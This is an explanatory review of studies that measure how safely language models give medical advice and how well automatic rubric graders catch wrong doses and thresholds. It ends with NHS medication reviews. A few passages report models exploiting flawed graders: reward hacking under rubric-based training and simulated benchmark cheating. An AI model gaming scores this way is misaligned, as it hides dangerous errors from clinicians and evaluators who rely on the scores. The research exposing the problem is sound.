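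Every case behind these figures is a problem that a doctor found puzzling enough to send to a specialist, and most questions that people put to chatbots are simpler. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore read too much into the figures when they take them to mean that GPT-5.5's answers to health questions could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to straightforward primary care visits or to hospital patients.

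The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who offers reassurance and recommends no tests or treatment. This "do nothing" option could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated. They argue that the risk of using a model has to be weighed against the risk of going without advice, especially where specialists are scarce.

Doing nothing is a weak baseline, though, because a doctor who writes to a specialist has already noticed a problem and will usually do something while waiting for the reply. The 37% figure is more useful for interpreting the models' results. Recommending nothing cannot be a severe error of commission, so 37% must be the share of cases with at least one action that is dangerous to omit. If about 80% of GPT-5.5's severe cases were due to omissions, it missed something vital in about 7 of every 37 such cases, or one in five. The same calculation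 gives about half for the worst model. These estimates are rough because the 80% refers to errors across all models, not to cases for each one.

The same arithmetic suggests that severe errors of commission were uncommon, affecting about 2% of cases for GPT-5.5. But the patients were outpatients, often with no operation or injection planned, so the models had few chances to recommend a contraindicated procedure. They could hardly have made the dangerous choices of spinal anesthesia that Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız found in surgical cases.

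#### Clinical tools and general models

The four clinical tools had the lowest severe error rates and, as a group, higher F1 scores than the four best general models. Prompts that encouraged complete answers raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, but the clinical tools still scored higher.

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four clinical tools, although AMBOSS announced that it "ranks #1". The 1,000 variants repeat the same 100 clinical problems, so they add little information about how a tool would handle new problems. Three severe errors in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 9%.

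The study doesn't show that retrieval caused the clinical tools' lead, because these commercial tools also differ from general chatbots in their underlying models and instructions, and the study did not vary these one at a time. Wu and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which general-purpose models beat specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

All the models did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the right advice was the same. The clinical tools declined less than the general models. A doctor who describes the same patient in a slightly different way may therefore get a less complete plan.

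Wu and colleagues keep some of the cases private, in case developers train their models on the published ones. Scores on the public and private cases were closely correlated (0.95). To see how cheating would affect scores, the researchers trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern.

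### Physicians with and without a model

In the randomized study, 101 attending physicians from across the United States each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians, and their plans were scored with the same rubric.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The difference was larger between cases in which they used AI and cases in which they did not. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the physicians chose when to use AI, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

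Many physicians made little use of the model. Only 72 sent it any messages, averaging 1.8 per case, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Even with AI, their plans scored lower than those of the leading models alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

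This calculation makes accepting every suggestion look like the best policy, and it often will be on a benchmark where most severe errors are omissions. It would be a poor policy for a plan with a contraindicated procedure, because the physician must reject the procedure to protect the patient. The study does not show how often physicians rejected harmful suggestions.

Part of the gap between physicians and models may also come from how they write. A physician who always tells patients when to come back may not bother to put it in a plan, which counts as an omission under the rubric. The researchers reduced this problem by giving physicians and models similar instructions to be complete. But physicians need time to type out every routine step, which a model can do in seconds.

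### Models that review each other's plans

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a second model could repair the first model's plan. In the December 2025 version, an "advisor" model wrote the plan, and one or two "guardian" models were given the case and told to revise the plan to prevent harm. The odds of reaching the top quarter for safety were 5.9 times as high for these teams as for a single model. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams of copies of one model.

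The 2026 version found a smaller benefit from mixing models. Review by a different model raised F1 by 2.6 percentage points over self-review. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether the models were different. Wu and colleagues warn that a badly chosen team can do worse than a single model, for example if a weak model does the final review.

A reviewer can raise the score mainly by adding missing tests and advice, because omissions dominate it. The improvement therefore does not show that reviewers find wrong targets or dates. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, a correction step sometimes replaced a right number with a wrong one, and a gain in average F1 could hide a few such errors.

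### Why omissions dominate

A second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), also found more harm from omission than from commission, for each of the six models it tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for commission harm, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. However, the scoring was done by Anthropic's Opus model, which was also the tested model with the lowest omission harm.

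The size of the imbalance in NOHARM partly reflects the benchmark's scoring rules. An action counts as omitted unless the automatic graders find it in the text, so a step that the plan implies but does not state can count as a severe error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy", but they report that the graders agreed well with physicians on whether a plan contained an action (kappa above 0.8).

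In the 2025 version, the best models outperformed the others mainly by omitting vital tests and counseling, such as advice on warning signs, less often. If a doctor reads the draft, some of these omissions will do no harm because the doctor would order the test or give the advice anyway. A patient who asks a chatbot directly has no such protection, but NOHARM gives the omission the same rating in both settings.

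A benchmark that penalizes omissions could also reward models for recommending too much. The physicians who rated the actions considered only medical harm, not cost. Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Wu and colleagues answer that many wasteful actions fall into the uncertain category. Models that recommended more actions did not make fewer harmful errors in the 2025 version, and a penalty for length barely changed the ranking in the 2026 version.

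The raters' background is harder to correct for. Most of them work at academic hospitals such as Stanford's and Harvard's, and Wu and colleagues concede that the ratings reflect how such centers practice. Where possible, the researchers assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case, which guards against one hospital's habits but not those these hospitals share. A rural doctor might reasonably treat a patient whom a Stanford specialist would refer. European specialists might also have rated some actions differently, given how far national guidelines differ on INR and glucose targets.

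### A wrong number inside a correct action

NOHARM handles a wrong drug better than a wrong number. Many of the listed actions include a dose and a duration, and a plan with the right drug but the wrong dose or duration gets half credit. This is better than ignoring the number, but it doesn't reflect the size of the error. A dose 20% too low and a dose ten times too high could both earn half credit, although only the second might kill the patient. The larger dose would count as a severe commission only if the list included it as a separate, inappropriate action.

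How graders would score wrong target ranges and monitoring intervals is even less clear. Suppose the plan for the woman on warfarin sets her INR target at 2.0 to 3.0 instead of 2.5 to 3.5. Her plan keeps its F1 of 0.85 if the graders look only for "continue warfarin", and drops to 0.72 if they extend the half-credit rule to targets. Neither score reflects that the wrong target could lead to a clot on her valve. The same problem arises if the plan rechecks her INR in four weeks instead of one, since graders might still credit it for including the test.

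The kappa above 0.8 does not show whether graders detect such errors. If most plans contain the right numbers, a grader that ignored the numbers would still agree with physicians nearly all the time. The 1,000 variants don't test this either, because they change the description of the patient but not the plan.

Models can instead judge the harm of the whole answer, without a list of actions. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small models score 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions. Each model rated every answer from 0 to 1 on seven types of harm. The "informational" score covers numerical errors and outdated advice, so in principle it could reflect a wrong target range. The system flagged an answer as critical if the median score for any type of harm reached 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of the answers to questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam,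 mostly for informational harm.

The jurors' harm scores differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for informational harm were only 0.40 times the jury's average, while Gemma 3 scored social harm at about twice the average. Taking the median keeps one outlying juror from deciding the result, but it also means that at least three of the five must detect an error. If only two detect a wrong INR range for a mechanical mitral valve, their high scores alone cannot raise the median to 0.4.

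## Experiments that plant errors to test automatic grading

Planting an error in an answer tests whether an automatic grader detects it, since the score should then fall. This test is more direct than measuring agreement with physicians, which is high for NOHARM's automatic graders but does not show that they detect wrong numbers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to three medical benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was an unchanged score.

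### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, most of them with patients. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points go to things a good answer contains, and negative points to things it should not contain. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion separately whether the answer meets it. The score is then:

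score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / sum of the positive points

An answer with enough harmful content can score below zero, and accounts differ on how such scores are averaged. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which hides how bad the worst answers are. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps the negative scores and limits only the average. If one answer scores 0.6 and another −0.4, the average is 0.3 by the first method and 0.1 by the second.

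HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 tasks that physicians wrote from their own work, such as treatment questions, medical notes and searches for evidence. GPT-5.4 grades the answers. Its rubrics average only about two criteria per task, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used. It also adjusts for length, using a formula that *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as:

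adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

A 4,400-character answer therefore loses about 0.07. After this adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 59 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 scores 58.

### A hundredfold dose with the same score

Farrow and colleagues begin with two versions of one answer, one with a safe instruction and the other with a dose a hundred times too high. A grader using the same rubric for both gave them indistinguishable scores.

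An invented rubric shows how this can happen. The woman with the mechanical mitral valve asks whether to keep taking her usual 3 mg of warfarin a day now that she is on an antibiotic. A good answer is to continue for now, have her INR tested within a week and aim for 2.5 to 3.5. The altered answer is identical except that the dose is 300 mg a day, which could cause fatal bleeding.

| Criterion | Points | 3 mg answer | 300 mg answer |
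|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends continuing warfarin | 7 | met | met |
| Recommends an INR test within a week | 6 | met | met |
| Explains which signs of bleeding need urgent care | 5 | met | met |
| Asks about other medicines | 2 | not met | not met |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar painkiller | −8 | not met | not met |

Both answers score 18/20 = 0.90. The grader made no mistake, because both answers recommend continuing warfarin and the rubric contains nothing about the dose.

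Suppose the author adds 5 points for stating the dose as 3 mg. The good answer now scores 23/25 = 0.92, and the dangerous one scores 18/25 = 0.72, the same as an answer that leaves out the dose. Another criterion that deducts 10 points for raising the dose would lower the dangerous answer's score to 8/25 = 0.32.

Neither addition would catch an INR target of 2.0 to 3.0, which would need its own criterion. The rubric would catch an INR test scheduled four weeks away, but only because its author wrote "within a week".

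### Planting one error at a time

Farrow and colleagues used 500 HealthBench conversations, 514 HealthBench Professional tasks and 521 cases from LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from real medical cases posted online. They produced each pair of answers in six steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model answered the question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could fit the answer. A type went ahead only if both agreed.
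3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made a small edit that introduced one error of that type, without seeing the rubric. If the answer stated a dose in several places, the model was to change them all.
4. A program checked the size of the edit. A threshold or dosage error could replace no more than six tokens.
5. Another model checked that the edit introduced exactly one error, that the error could affect diagnosis or management, and that the answer still read fluently.
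6. The benchmark's usual grader scored both versions with the same rubric.

This produced 6,344 pairs. Besides threshold errors, the 13 error types include dosage errors (a wrong dose, frequency or schedule), missed contraindications, and treatment errors (a treatment that contradicts the evidence, presented as established practice). A wrong date for a follow-up test would probably count as a dosage error, because the instructions for that type cover anything that sets when or how often something happens. The results do not list such dates separately, so they can't show how well rubrics catch wrong monitoring intervals.

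The size of the threshold errors is also a little unclear. The list of error types gives the example of a blood pressure target changed from 130/80 to 135/85, but the instructions for the checking model give the same change as an example of one too small to accept. The errors that passed were therefore probably larger than this example.

#### Whether the errors mattered

Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Each pair went to two reviewers, who said whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They saw the edit highlighted, so the review did not test whether they would have noticed it.

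Reviewers said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the altered one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers said yes, because aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the liver and brain.

The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, but chance would produce about 68% agreement because four in five answers were yes. Most of the disagreement concerned four error types, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence, for which reviewers agreed on only 36% of pairs. Every reviewer said yes on threshold and dosage errors, although there were only nine pairs of each type.

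### How often the score stayed the same

The table shows the share of pairs in which the original and altered answers received the same score.

| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold error | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Dosage error | 69% | 85% | 93% |
| Overgeneralization | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| Omission | 56% | 76% | 88% |
| Missed contraindication | 39% | 70% | 74% |
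| Treatment error | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| Under-triage (urgent care advised too late) | 24% | 64% | 86% |
| All 13 types | 58% | 77% | 89% |

Overgeneralization, which stretches a finding from one group of patients to a broader one, is the closest of the 13 types to protocol-like advice.

Planting an error sometimes raised the score. On HealthBench, answers with a wrong threshold scored lower than the originals in 16% of pairs and higher in 12%. A wrong threshold does not improve an answer, so the rises must come from inconsistent grading, and many of the falls probably do too. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench answers again on another day, 13% of pairs switched from one result (fall, tie or rise) to another. For missed contraindications, by contrast, the altered answer scored lower in 57% of pairs and higher in only 5%.

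HealthBench Professional was the worst at detecting planted errors, although its questions come from clinicians. It has about two grading criteria per task, so usually none of them covers the planted error.

The original answers came from o3, and nobody had checked them for errors. Any mistake o3 made appears in both versions, so the comparison depends only on the planted error. But the researchers chose where to plant errors based on where an edit was possible, not where models tend to go wrong. The results therefore show how likely a rubric is to miss each type of error, but not how many errors the models make.

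### Why rubrics miss wrong numbers

A physician writes the rubric before seeing the answer. The physician can easily predict that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can't list every wrong number a model might give. Farrow and colleagues had three models check whether each HealthBench rubric contained a question-specific criterion about the content that the planted error changed. No such criterion existed for 88% of threshold errors, 72% of dosage errors, 47% of missed contraindications and 24% of under-triage errors.

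#### Removing the criteria that check facts

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how much depends on criteria that name facts. It used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a plausible false one. To summarize the scores, the researchers used a paired AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half the share of ties

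A value of 1 means the correct answer always scores higher. A grader that chose at random would get 0.5, as would one that always gave both answers the same score.

On the 195 hardest questions, detailed rubrics scored the correct answer higher in 77.4% of pairs and tied in 3.6%, for an AUROC of 0.792 with ties counted as half. About 79% of the criteria checked a specific fact. Without them, the correct answer scored higher in only 46.7% of pairs and tied in 39.0%, and the AUROC fell to 0.662. The remaining criteria, such as clarity and completeness, often could not distinguish a true answer from a false one.

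Even 0.792 overstates how well ordinary rubrics perform, because the program that wrote these rubrics had access to the research abstracts from which the correct answers came. On the three benchmarks with planted errors, where the original answer serves as the correct one, the AUROC was 0.60 for HealthBench, 0.54 for LiveMedBench and 0.52 for HealthBench Professional.

#### Longer rubrics and stronger graders

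Adding grading criteria does not necessarily help a grader detect planted errors. On HealthBench questions with more criteria, the original answer and the version with the error tied less often, but the additional score differences went in both directions. When the scores differed, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time on the questions with the fewest criteria and 68% of the time on those with the most. Criteria unrelated to the error give the grader more chances to be inconsistent without helping it find the error.

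A stronger grader helps with some errors but not others. On a set of HealthBench pairs with errors planted by another model, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the AUROC for missed contraindications from 0.70 to 0.83. The AUROC for threshold errors was 0.55 with GPT-4.1 and 0.54 with Gemini. A capable model's knowledge that a drug is dangerous for a patient may influence its verdict on a general criterion. But knowledge of the correct blood pressure target makes no difference if the criterion only requires the answer to mention one.

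Other tests fit this explanation. *RubricRobustness* introduced flaws into answers that graders had already scored. The graders reliably lowered the score when it reversed a statement. Changing "continue warfarin" to "stop warfarin" contradicts a criterion, but changing the dose usually does not. The graders often failed to penalize irrelevant filler, which no criterion covers either.

Graders can agree with each other and still miss errors. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three models grade small chatbots' answers to patients' questions for risky language. The graders agreed fairly well on whether an answer gave the patient dosing instructions (Krippendorff's alpha 0.70) and on contraindications (0.62). But Doshi deliberately left correctness out of the rubric, so these figures do not measure whether the graders would recognize a wrong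 dose.

### Targeted criteria and fact checks

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they turned each of the 13 error types into a criterion worth −7 points. The criterion for threshold errors, for example, is met when the answer recommends the right action with the wrong number. GPT-4.1 applied these criteria to all the original and altered HealthBench answers.

The other remedy was a fact check, in which GPT-4.1 split an answer into about 32 claims, turned each into a Google search and judged whether the results supported it. The researchers ran this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The table's fact-check figures for planted errors also count an error as missed if it never appeared among the extracted claims.

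| Error | Criterion flagged the altered answer | Criterion flagged the original | Fact check flagged the planted error | Fact check flagged the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold error | 17% | 2% | 61% | 53% |
| Dosage error | 31% | 1% | 83% | 56% |
| Missed contraindication | 57% | 0% | 90% | 62% |
| Treatment error | 62% | 0% | 97% | 61% |
| Fabricated evidence | 91% | 1% | 100% | 54% |

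The targeted criteria seldom flagged original answers, but they missed most threshold and dosage errors even though they described exactly what to look for. GPT-4.1 still had to supply the correct numbers itself because the criteria did not include them. A reviewer could trust the threshold criterion more when it flagged an answer than when it did not.

The fact check found far more errors but also flagged more than half of the original text. For thresholds, it flagged 22 of 36 wrong numbers and 19 of 36 original ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of an error. Nobody had verified the original claims, so some may have been wrong, but o3 would have to be wrong remarkably often to explain all the flags on them. Web search results are also a poor source for a target that depends on the patient. The checker in the European cardiology study also flagged many correct claims.

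Better sources might reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, which can check claims against a collection of medical texts. But it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

#### False alarms about real studies

With the most successful targeted criterion, GPT-4.1 flagged 91% of the answers with fabricated evidence, but apparently because it did not recognize the studies. It still flagged 29 of 30 answers when the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, and 8 of 10 when the real studies were from before 2024. The low false-alarm rate on original answers therefore understates how often the criterion would flag answers that cite real research.

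In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), software records which sources a model retrieves and a program checks whether each cited source is among them, so the check doesn't rely on the grader's memory. The number check proposed in the European cardiology study would work similarly. *EvidenceAgentBench* also shows how easily a penalty can go wrong. In a first run, the grader treated 14 of 30 empty answers as refusals, and the researchers had to reword the criterion.

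*Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) generates each rubric from medical documents that a search program retrieves for the question. Such a rubric could include the current INR target even if no physician thought to add it. Using the rubrics as feedback improved answer quality by 9.2%. According to Farrow and colleagues, however, the errors planted to test these rubrics were designed to contradict them. The test therefore could not show how errors outside the rubric would be graded.

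### Implausible values in the question

The wrong number can also be in the information given to a model. If a typing error turns an INR of 2.5 into 25, a plan based on that value would stop the warfarin and reverse its effect, leaving a patient with a mechanical valve unprotected against clots. A good plan would start with a repeat test.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) included physiologically impossible values in a test of 192 HealthBench cases. The researchers' system chose a criterion that the model had met on the original question, then altered the question to make the model fail that criterion. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average.

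That failure rate covers questions with impossible values, distracting stories and misleading suggestions together, but Pan and colleagues report that impossible values were highly effective at causing failures on both HealthBench and multiple-choice exam questions. The system designed every alteration to cause a failure, so ordinary typing errors would presumably cause fewer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

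A test from a neighboring field suggests that newer models still have this problem. *PhysDox* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find physically unworkable steps in plans for recording body signals. They missed 20.2% of the fatal flaws, most often by calling them minor rather than overlooking them completely. In the best-performing setup, the model ignored the problem in 41 of 76 misses and noticed it but played it down in the other 35. A grader that played down errors in a treatment plan could mention the wrong dose in its explanation and still take off too few points.

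### What happens when models train on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the 3 mg and 300 mg answers both score 0.90, training encourages them equally. This would not correct a model that already tended to make such dosing errors, though it would not teach the model to prefer 300 mg either.

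Training can also make accuracy worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked medical models through training on rubric scores and repeated the analysis on HealthBench. The models' answers kept winning comparisons on completeness, but in every run they eventually lost more often than they won on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and safety. The decline was steeper when a weaker model did the grading.

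About 76% of the HealthBench criteria in that analysis reward an answer for including something, so adding material is often the easiest way to gain points. Each added recommendation could contain a wrong dose or date. Farrow and colleagues also found that graders caught planted errors less often in longer answers. HealthBench Professional's length adjustment discourages padding, but it doesn't penalize errors that leave the length unchanged, such as replacing an INR target of 2.5 to 3.5 with 2.0 to 3.0.

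Adding targeted criteria to the reward could reduce errors that the grader can detect, such as some contraindicated drugs, but it could also train the model on the grader's mistakes. For example, a model that lost 7 points whenever GPT-4.1 failed to recognize a study would learn to avoid citing recent research, including the trials behind the newest guidelines.

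## Reviews of real patient records: guideline advice that does not fit the patient

Real patient records contain years of diagnoses, test results and old prescriptions, often without the reasons behind them, while test cases usually contain little beyond the facts that decide the answer. Models that work from real records are good at noticing that something may be wrong, but their main weakness is giving protocol-like advice that does not fit the patient.

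### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a model carry out medication reviews for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A clinician doing such a review goes through everything a patient takes and decides what to change. The records covered 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside and could not leave a secure computing environment, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025 whose weights anyone can download. The model had no access to guidelines or drug reference works.

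The researchers selected 300 patients and dropped 23 because of poor data. About a third had set off at least one of ten automatic rules for risky prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another third had set off none but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of prescriptions. The rest were other patients who had set off no rule, half of whom the model had flagged for action. One clinician with expertise in medication safety graded the problems the model listed and the action it proposed for each patient.

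The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action, a specificity of 83.1%. But it got all the problems and the action right in only 130 patients (46.9%), and 59 of those needed no action. Among the 206 patients with a problem, the model was completely right for 71 (34%). For 85 others it missed a problem or listed a false one, and for the remaining 50 it found the right problems but proposed an action that was partly or wholly wrong.

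#### One reviewer who could see the answers

The clinician graded each case with the model's answer on the screen and may have leaned towards it, an effect called anchoring. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. The model again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had initially flagged, but it left only 62.9% of the others unflagged. At those rates, a rerun would match the clinician's verdicts on whether action was needed in about 88% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the answers the clinician had seen.

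The perfect detection rate is therefore the least reliable result. It means the clinician accepted all 59 of the model's "no action" answers, although the model would have flagged more than a third of those patients on another run.

The clinician may also have been too ready to confirm problems. Normand and colleagues estimate that 41.5% of patients in the wider population needed a change in treatment. This is possible in a region with more poverty than the national average, but it is high for adults of all ages.

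### Five causes of failure

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when facts are missing | 51 | Told a 32-year-old woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Gap between protocol and patient | 49 | Recommended calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old woman with dementia in palliative care |
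| Gap between protocol and practice | 30 | Treated ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, although the intended dose was 3.75 mg |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Claimed that a heart drug contained an opioid |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Stopped metformin in a patient with poor kidney function and an HbA1c of 77 mmol/mol (about 9.2%) without replacing it |

The researchers' prompt probably caused some of the overconfidence. To keep the model from answering every case with a suggestion to see a doctor, they required a specific action that would resolve the problem. They allowed "refer to specialist" only if the model also stated what needed to happen. In 42 of the 51 overconfident cases, the model acted before gathering information it needed, but the model had no way to request more.

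#### The gap between protocol and patient

The clearest example was a very frail 80-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease, heart failure and narrowed coronary arteries. She had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The model treated each missing drug as an error and recommended restarting all four.

Heart disease guidelines support each recommendation, and the clinician thought they might suit a younger, stronger patient. For this woman, stopping the drugs was appropriate end-of-life planning. The coded record did not give the reason, but four heart drugs were stopped at the same time, which suggests a decision rather than an oversight.

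The benefit of a preventive drug depends on how long the patient is likely to live. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of a heart attack from 5% to 4%. It would prevent a heart attack in about one patient in 15 over ten years, but only about one in 200 over six months, while side effects such as dizziness and falls could begin within days. A guideline based on trials that lasted years can therefore give poor advice for someone with months to live, even if it is right about the drug.

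The same problem arose with a blood pressure target when the model proposed adding ramipril for an 82-year-old woman with severe hypertension, to bring her blood pressure below 140/90. The clinician was concerned about her frailty and risk of falls, and pointed out that people over 80 may have a higher target. British guidance sets it at 150/90 for most of them. The model therefore gave protocol-like advice and also used the wrong threshold.

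Sometimes two of a patient's diseases called for opposite actions. One patient with atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low blood pressure was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. The model sensibly recommended stopping one of them but chose nebivolol, a beta-blocker that was also controlling the patient's heart rate. Without it, the patient could have been admitted to hospital with a dangerously fast heartbeat. The clinician considered amlodipine safer to stop because it lowers blood pressure without controlling the heart rate.

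The model also left patients on drugs they could probably do without. An 84-year-old man with dementia in palliative care was taking a high-dose statin and had abnormal liver tests. The model reduced the dose, but the clinician would have offered to stop the drug. This plan, like the one that restarted the 80-year-old woman's drugs, took too little account of the patient's short life expectancy.

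Missing information explains only some of these errors. The records had no free-text notes about what patients wanted, but they included frailty scores and entries on the palliative care register. The prompt also included an instruction to consider end-of-life care and an exception for very frail patients, in whom preventive drugs did not require action. The model still recommended restarting the woman's four drugs, so adding the exception to the prompt was not enough to prevent the error.

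#### The gap between protocol and practice

A patient can have two prescriptions for the same drug because no single tablet contains the right dose. The model often treated such pairs as mistakes, although the prompt described them as common good practice. For a woman taking 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril, a blood pressure drug, it recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

A misunderstanding in another case could have done more harm. A pregnant 30-year-old had two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine, and the model added them up to 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. A 225 mg dose had replaced the earlier one, and the record noted that she was not taking both. Stopping venlafaxine suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and her depression might have returned.

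The model also treated gaps in the general practice record as gaps in treatment. For a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and no insulin on her medication list, it recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot survive for long without insulin, and the record showed this woman regularly checked her glucose with a sensor. She was almost certainly getting insulin from a hospital, probably for an insulin pump. A doctor who followed the advice without asking her could have given her a second supply of insulin and caused severe hypoglycemia.

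Whether a reading is normal can also depend on where the patient is. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-4o's advice in Kenyan clinics. The model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where somewhat lower readings are normal because the city lies about 1,800 meters above sea level. Physicians judged that 99% of the model's responses matched local guidelines, yet 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

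### Wrong facts, and how many failures they explain

Wrong facts accounted for 25 of the 178 failures (14%) in the NHS study. In 11 patients, the model applied thresholds that contradicted British guidance. It flagged a 49-year-old man's 30 mg dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, as too high because it used a 20 mg maximum for anyone over 45. The British maximum is 40 mg at his age and drops to 20 mg for people over 65, so the model may have applied a real limit to the wrong age group, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did with European heart guidelines.

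Five other failures involved invented ingredients. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug that prevents angina. For one patient, the model wrote that it contained the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, for another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and for a third that it was an opioid. Each mistake created a false drug interaction or duplication. A lookup in a drug database would prevent such errors because a brand's ingredients don't depend on the patient.

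At least one of the supposed threshold errors looks like a mistake by the clinician. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischemic heart disease, and the clinician objected that her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. But that score is for people who don't yet have heart disease. British guidance recommends a statin for patients who already have it, whatever their score, and at a higher dose than the model proposed. A second reviewer might have caught this.

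#### Six to one

By this count, failures of context outnumbered factual errors by 153 to 25, or about six to one. The researchers developed their categories while reading the failures, and some cases could fit either group. For example, they classed the 30 misunderstandings of British practice as failures of context but also described them as a gap in the model's knowledge. Counting these as factual errors would lower the ratio to 123 to 55, or about two to one.

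Some of the failures attributed to rigid thresholds also involve wrong facts. In one case, the model recommended a lower dose of the anticoagulant apixaban for a 68-year-old man because of his creatinine level. The dosing rule requires a second factor, such as an age of at least 80 or a low body weight, and he had neither. The model either got the rule wrong or misapplied it, and a reviewer could see this without special knowledge of the patient.

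Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, found a similar pattern in cases from online medical communities. In the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models, including GPT-5.2, neglect of the patient's context accounted for 35% to 48% of the errors and overgeneralized guidelines for 22% to 32%. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for 8% or less. However, GPT-4.1 classified these errors, and it missed most of the wrong thresholds in the experiments with planted errors, so it may have undercounted factual errors here too.

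Retrieval also did little for the strongest model in that study, GPT-5.2, raising its score on new cases only from 36.8% to 37.2%. It helped Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, more, raising its score from 8.7% to 15.5%. This would be expected if GPT-5.2 already knew most of the relevant facts but had trouble applying them. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, warn that retrieval can itself lead to "contextual errors", plausible answers that miss critical information about the patient or the situation.

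### How harmful the failures were

A clinician rated the harm each NHS failure would probably cause if staff followed the advice without checking it. The ratings were no harm for 48.3%, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm for 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death.

These percentages seem to be shares of the 147 patients whose answers were not completely right, since they fit that total better than the 178 separate failures. If so, the advice would have caused moderate or severe harm to 12 of the 277 patients (4%). Normand and colleagues point out that changes to long-term drugs may carry less risk than emergency decisions, so the rate might not be as low in intensive care.

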